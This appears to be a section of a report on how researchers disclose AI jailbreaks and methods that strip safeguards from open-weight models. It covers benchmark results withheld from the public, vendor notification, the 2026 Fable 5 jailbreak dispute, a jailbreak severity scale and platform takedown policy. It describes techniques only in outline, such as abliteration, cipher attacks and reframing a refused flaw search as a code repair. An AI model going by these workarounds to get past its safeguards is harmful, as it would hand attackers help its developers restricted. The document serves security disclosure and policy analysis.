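A delay is less useful if somebody else is about to release something similar. In 2026 OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, starting with a small list of vetted partners, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. In June Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, which scored about 39% on a test of finding one common type of software flaw, compared with 32% to 37% for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best American models in general reasoning, so the delay to GPT-5.6 held back some abilities but not others. Delaying publication of a removal method would probably help for less time, because an ordinary computer is enough to repeat the work.

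### Publishing results without the attacks

Researchers can also publish their measurements and keep the attacks private indefinitely. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tried known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard AI tests. The models gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of plain harmful requests and 18.65% of the same requests in jailbroken form. For the three smallest models, the rate rose by about 21 percentage points on average, though three is too few to say much about small models in general.

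| | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | An overall grade for each, and how much worse it did under attack | Each model's results by type of harm and type of attack |
| Attacks | Broad categories and how well each worked across all models | The specific attacks, the finished prompts and the code |
| Scoring | The marking rules and measured error rates | The grading models, their instructions and their thresholds |

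A company choosing a model can use the published column to avoid fragile models. An attacker learns which models are weakest and which broad types of jailbreak work best, but still has to find a prompt that works.

Keeping the prompts secret also protects the test. If MLCommons published its prompts, developers could train their models to refuse those prompts and get a better grade without making the models any safer. Defenders would then lose a useful measurement even if no attacker read the prompts.

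Withholding details means readers have to take a good deal on trust. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including real robustness, a failure to understand the altered requests, and mistakes by the automated graders, which tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The published figures aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

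MLCommons withheld each model's results by type of harm partly because it couldn't yet give proper margins of error. Child-safety experts had advised that such results would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, and MLCommons expects to publish them once they are accurate enough. For weapons of mass harm, it expects to only ever publish figures pooled across all the models.

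A general description of an attack is riskier for some weaknesses than for others. Someone who knows only the category of a jailbreak may need many attempts to find the right wording. But the idea behind abliteration fits in a sentence, and a specialist can work out much of the rest from it. Gokaslan and Cohen did the same with GPT-2, though from a much longer description.

### Sharing details on request

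Some researchers leave sensitive details out of a paper but offer them to people who ask. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes tests of hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It omits the exact prompts because, according to its disclosure statement, they would help people misuse the models without an equal benefit to research. Researchers who want to repeat the work can request the full materials from the author. Two test objectives are more sensitive, and only verified AI safety researchers can get summaries of them.

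The author told none of the three companies before publishing, reasoning that the general types of attack were already widely known. That is a reasonable argument for publishing the general types, but a weaker one for not telling the companies. They could have used the exact prompts to test their filters, and sending the prompts privately would not have helped attackers.

An individual author has few ways of checking who is requesting the material, and may stop answering after changing jobs. An organisation can keep better records. MLCommons stores its attacks and the models' responses for auditors and trusted researchers, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code, though a review from outside the consortium would be more convincing. Either arrangement works best with few recipients, because any of them could leak the material, as happened with the weights of Meta's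 first Llama model.

### Warning the developer first

Software researchers usually warn a vendor before they publish, and some AI researchers now do the same. According to the disclosure statement in *No, of Course I Can!* (2025), the researchers told OpenAI about a weakness on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal security report six days later. OpenAI paid them a bounty on 21 February. The researchers also told Anthropic. Both companies confirmed that they understood the weakness and gave permission to publish, but this doesn't mean they had repaired it. The researchers published hoping to warn other developers.

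Advance notice can lead to repairs when the developer controls the service. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a privacy flaw in hosted AI services that the researchers reported to 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix it or never answered. When the researchers published in November, users of those four companies' services were already protected without having to do anything. Waiting for all 28 would have left the other providers' users unaware of the danger, perhaps for years.

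Three months' notice doesn't let a developer fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, though the developer can use the time to prepare a public reply or start work on a safer successor. Notice is much more useful before the weights are released, when the developer can still fix the model or delay it. MLCommons gave the developers in its study 14 days' notice, which may be enough time to dispute a result but is hardly enough to retrain a model.

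This makes it easier to excuse Alice for not warning Google and Meta before it went to the Financial Times. The Irish Times reports that Alice didn't notify GitHub either. Unlike Google and Meta, GitHub hosted Heretic and could have removed it.

### Finding somebody to tell

Even researchers who want to warn developers before publishing may struggle to do so. Before publishing *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), the researchers emailed a report to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again on 20 May. They got no meaningful feedback and could find no other way to report a jailbreak. They then wrote to individual Anthropic researchers whose addresses they found on papers, and one replied. OpenAI had a form, and its support staff passed the report on. The researchers held back their findings to give both companies time.

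Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed remedies for this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted researchers to report flaws in AI systems on a standard form and follow agreed rules while testing. Developers would run reporting programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, including harmful answers as well as conventional security holes. They would also promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith, since trying to break a model's safeguards often violates the terms of service. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

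The promise of protection matters most for hosted models, where a company can end a researcher's work by closing their account. People who test an open-weight model on their own computers have no account to lose, but a company can still object to what they publish, as Meta did with Heretic's altered versions of Llama.

For open-weight models, the shared system would be more useful than notifying only the developer. It could also alert companies that run the model for customers, which can add their own filters, and platforms that host altered copies.

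### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 went through private channels and led to a public crisis. Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, the US Commerce Department responded to the reported jailbreak by imposing export controls that took both models offline.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the afternoon of 12 June the government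 gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, and the formal order followed a few hours later.

Very little of the evidence was public. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that Fable 5 had refused to look for security flaws in some code but had agreed to repair the code, which required finding them. She argued that defenders need a model to do this every day.

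*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could review code in a similar way. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter was evidence about models in general, not about Amazon's findings.

Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed that it was dangerous. Its first statement described a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement hadn't mentioned this. Anthropic had by then tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all could write the same code.

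The administration disagreed. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. An official said other models weren't a national security threat because they didn't exceed the standard Mythos had set. This suggests officials worried less about the flaws Amazon had found than about what a better jailbreak might get out of the same model.

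Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic admitted that the filter also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

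Outsiders could judge only part of this dispute. They could confirm that other models repair faulty code, but they couldn't check whether those models did as well as Fable 5 on Amazon's examples. They also couldn't tell whether Amazon's report contained something more worrying that Anthropic hadn't mentioned. Anthropic was losing business every day its models were offline, and it had chosen the only outside reader. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government.

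Amazon or Anthropic could have settled much of the argument by publishing the results alone. They could have listed the flaws in the code, along with the number of attempts and other models' scores on the same code. According to Moussouris, the flaws were either publicly known or planted by Amazon's researchers, so the list would have been almost useless to an attacker.

### Grading a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft that Anthropic published in July covers hacking and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures:

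- Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the answer is no distance at all, the jailbreak goes straight to CJS-0.
- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

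The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for instance when no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

On this scale, publishing a jailbreak can make it more severe, which gives a researcher a reason to report it privately first. Severity also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious before the flaw became known in December 2021, but every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero.

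If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would also have scored zero, because other models could do everything it had made Fable 5 do. Anthropic benefits from a scale that produces this result. But the measures are sensible, and a developer that receives dozens of reports a week needs a way to decide which to handle first.

The scale isn't designed to cover methods that remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and it would be less suitable for them. An automated tool such as Heretic would probably get high scores for breadth, ease and discoverability. But its score for capability gain would depend on what else was available, so the first altered version of a powerful model might score highly and the hundredth might score zero.

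Anthropic also opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of security flaws, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. This provides some of what Longpre and colleagues wanted. But the programme is for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, so a researcher who finds a way to get advice on biological weapons, or a jailbreak that affects five companies' models, needs another way to report it.

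### What platforms take down

Once a removal tool or an altered model is online, the company hosting it can do more than the original developer. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks in progress or malware campaigns. It allows source code that people could use to develop malware or exploits, because such code has educational value and benefits security researchers overall, according to The Irish Times. Heretic removes refusals and doesn't attack anyone's computer, so GitHub presumably permits it, and a warning from Alice would probably not have changed that.

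Hugging Face's ban on models designed for hacking appears stricter, but the company has enforced it narrowly. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In October the company removed one model advertised for cyberattacks but left similar ones up.

Both companies judge uploads mainly by purpose. This suits GitHub's ordinary business fairly well, since a security team may need the same exploit code as a criminal. It works poorly for altered models, because a maker can delete a sentence about cyberattacks from the description and upload the same file again. Removing that sentence helps a little, since it makes the model harder for criminals to find, but the model will still write the same malware.

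Maple and colleagues use a different test for their own releases. They consider whether the material only documents a weakness or substantially reduces the effort, skill or money needed to exploit it. An altered model is a problem under that test even when its description is innocent, because the user only has to download it. A platform that applied the test strictly would also remove models that people use for fiction or for studying refusals.

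Hugging Face already has a milder option, which lets a model's maker require users to log in and request access before downloading. If it required this for altered models, researchers could still get them and investigators would have a record of who had asked. An approved user could still post a copy elsewhere, but fewer people would come across altered models by chance.
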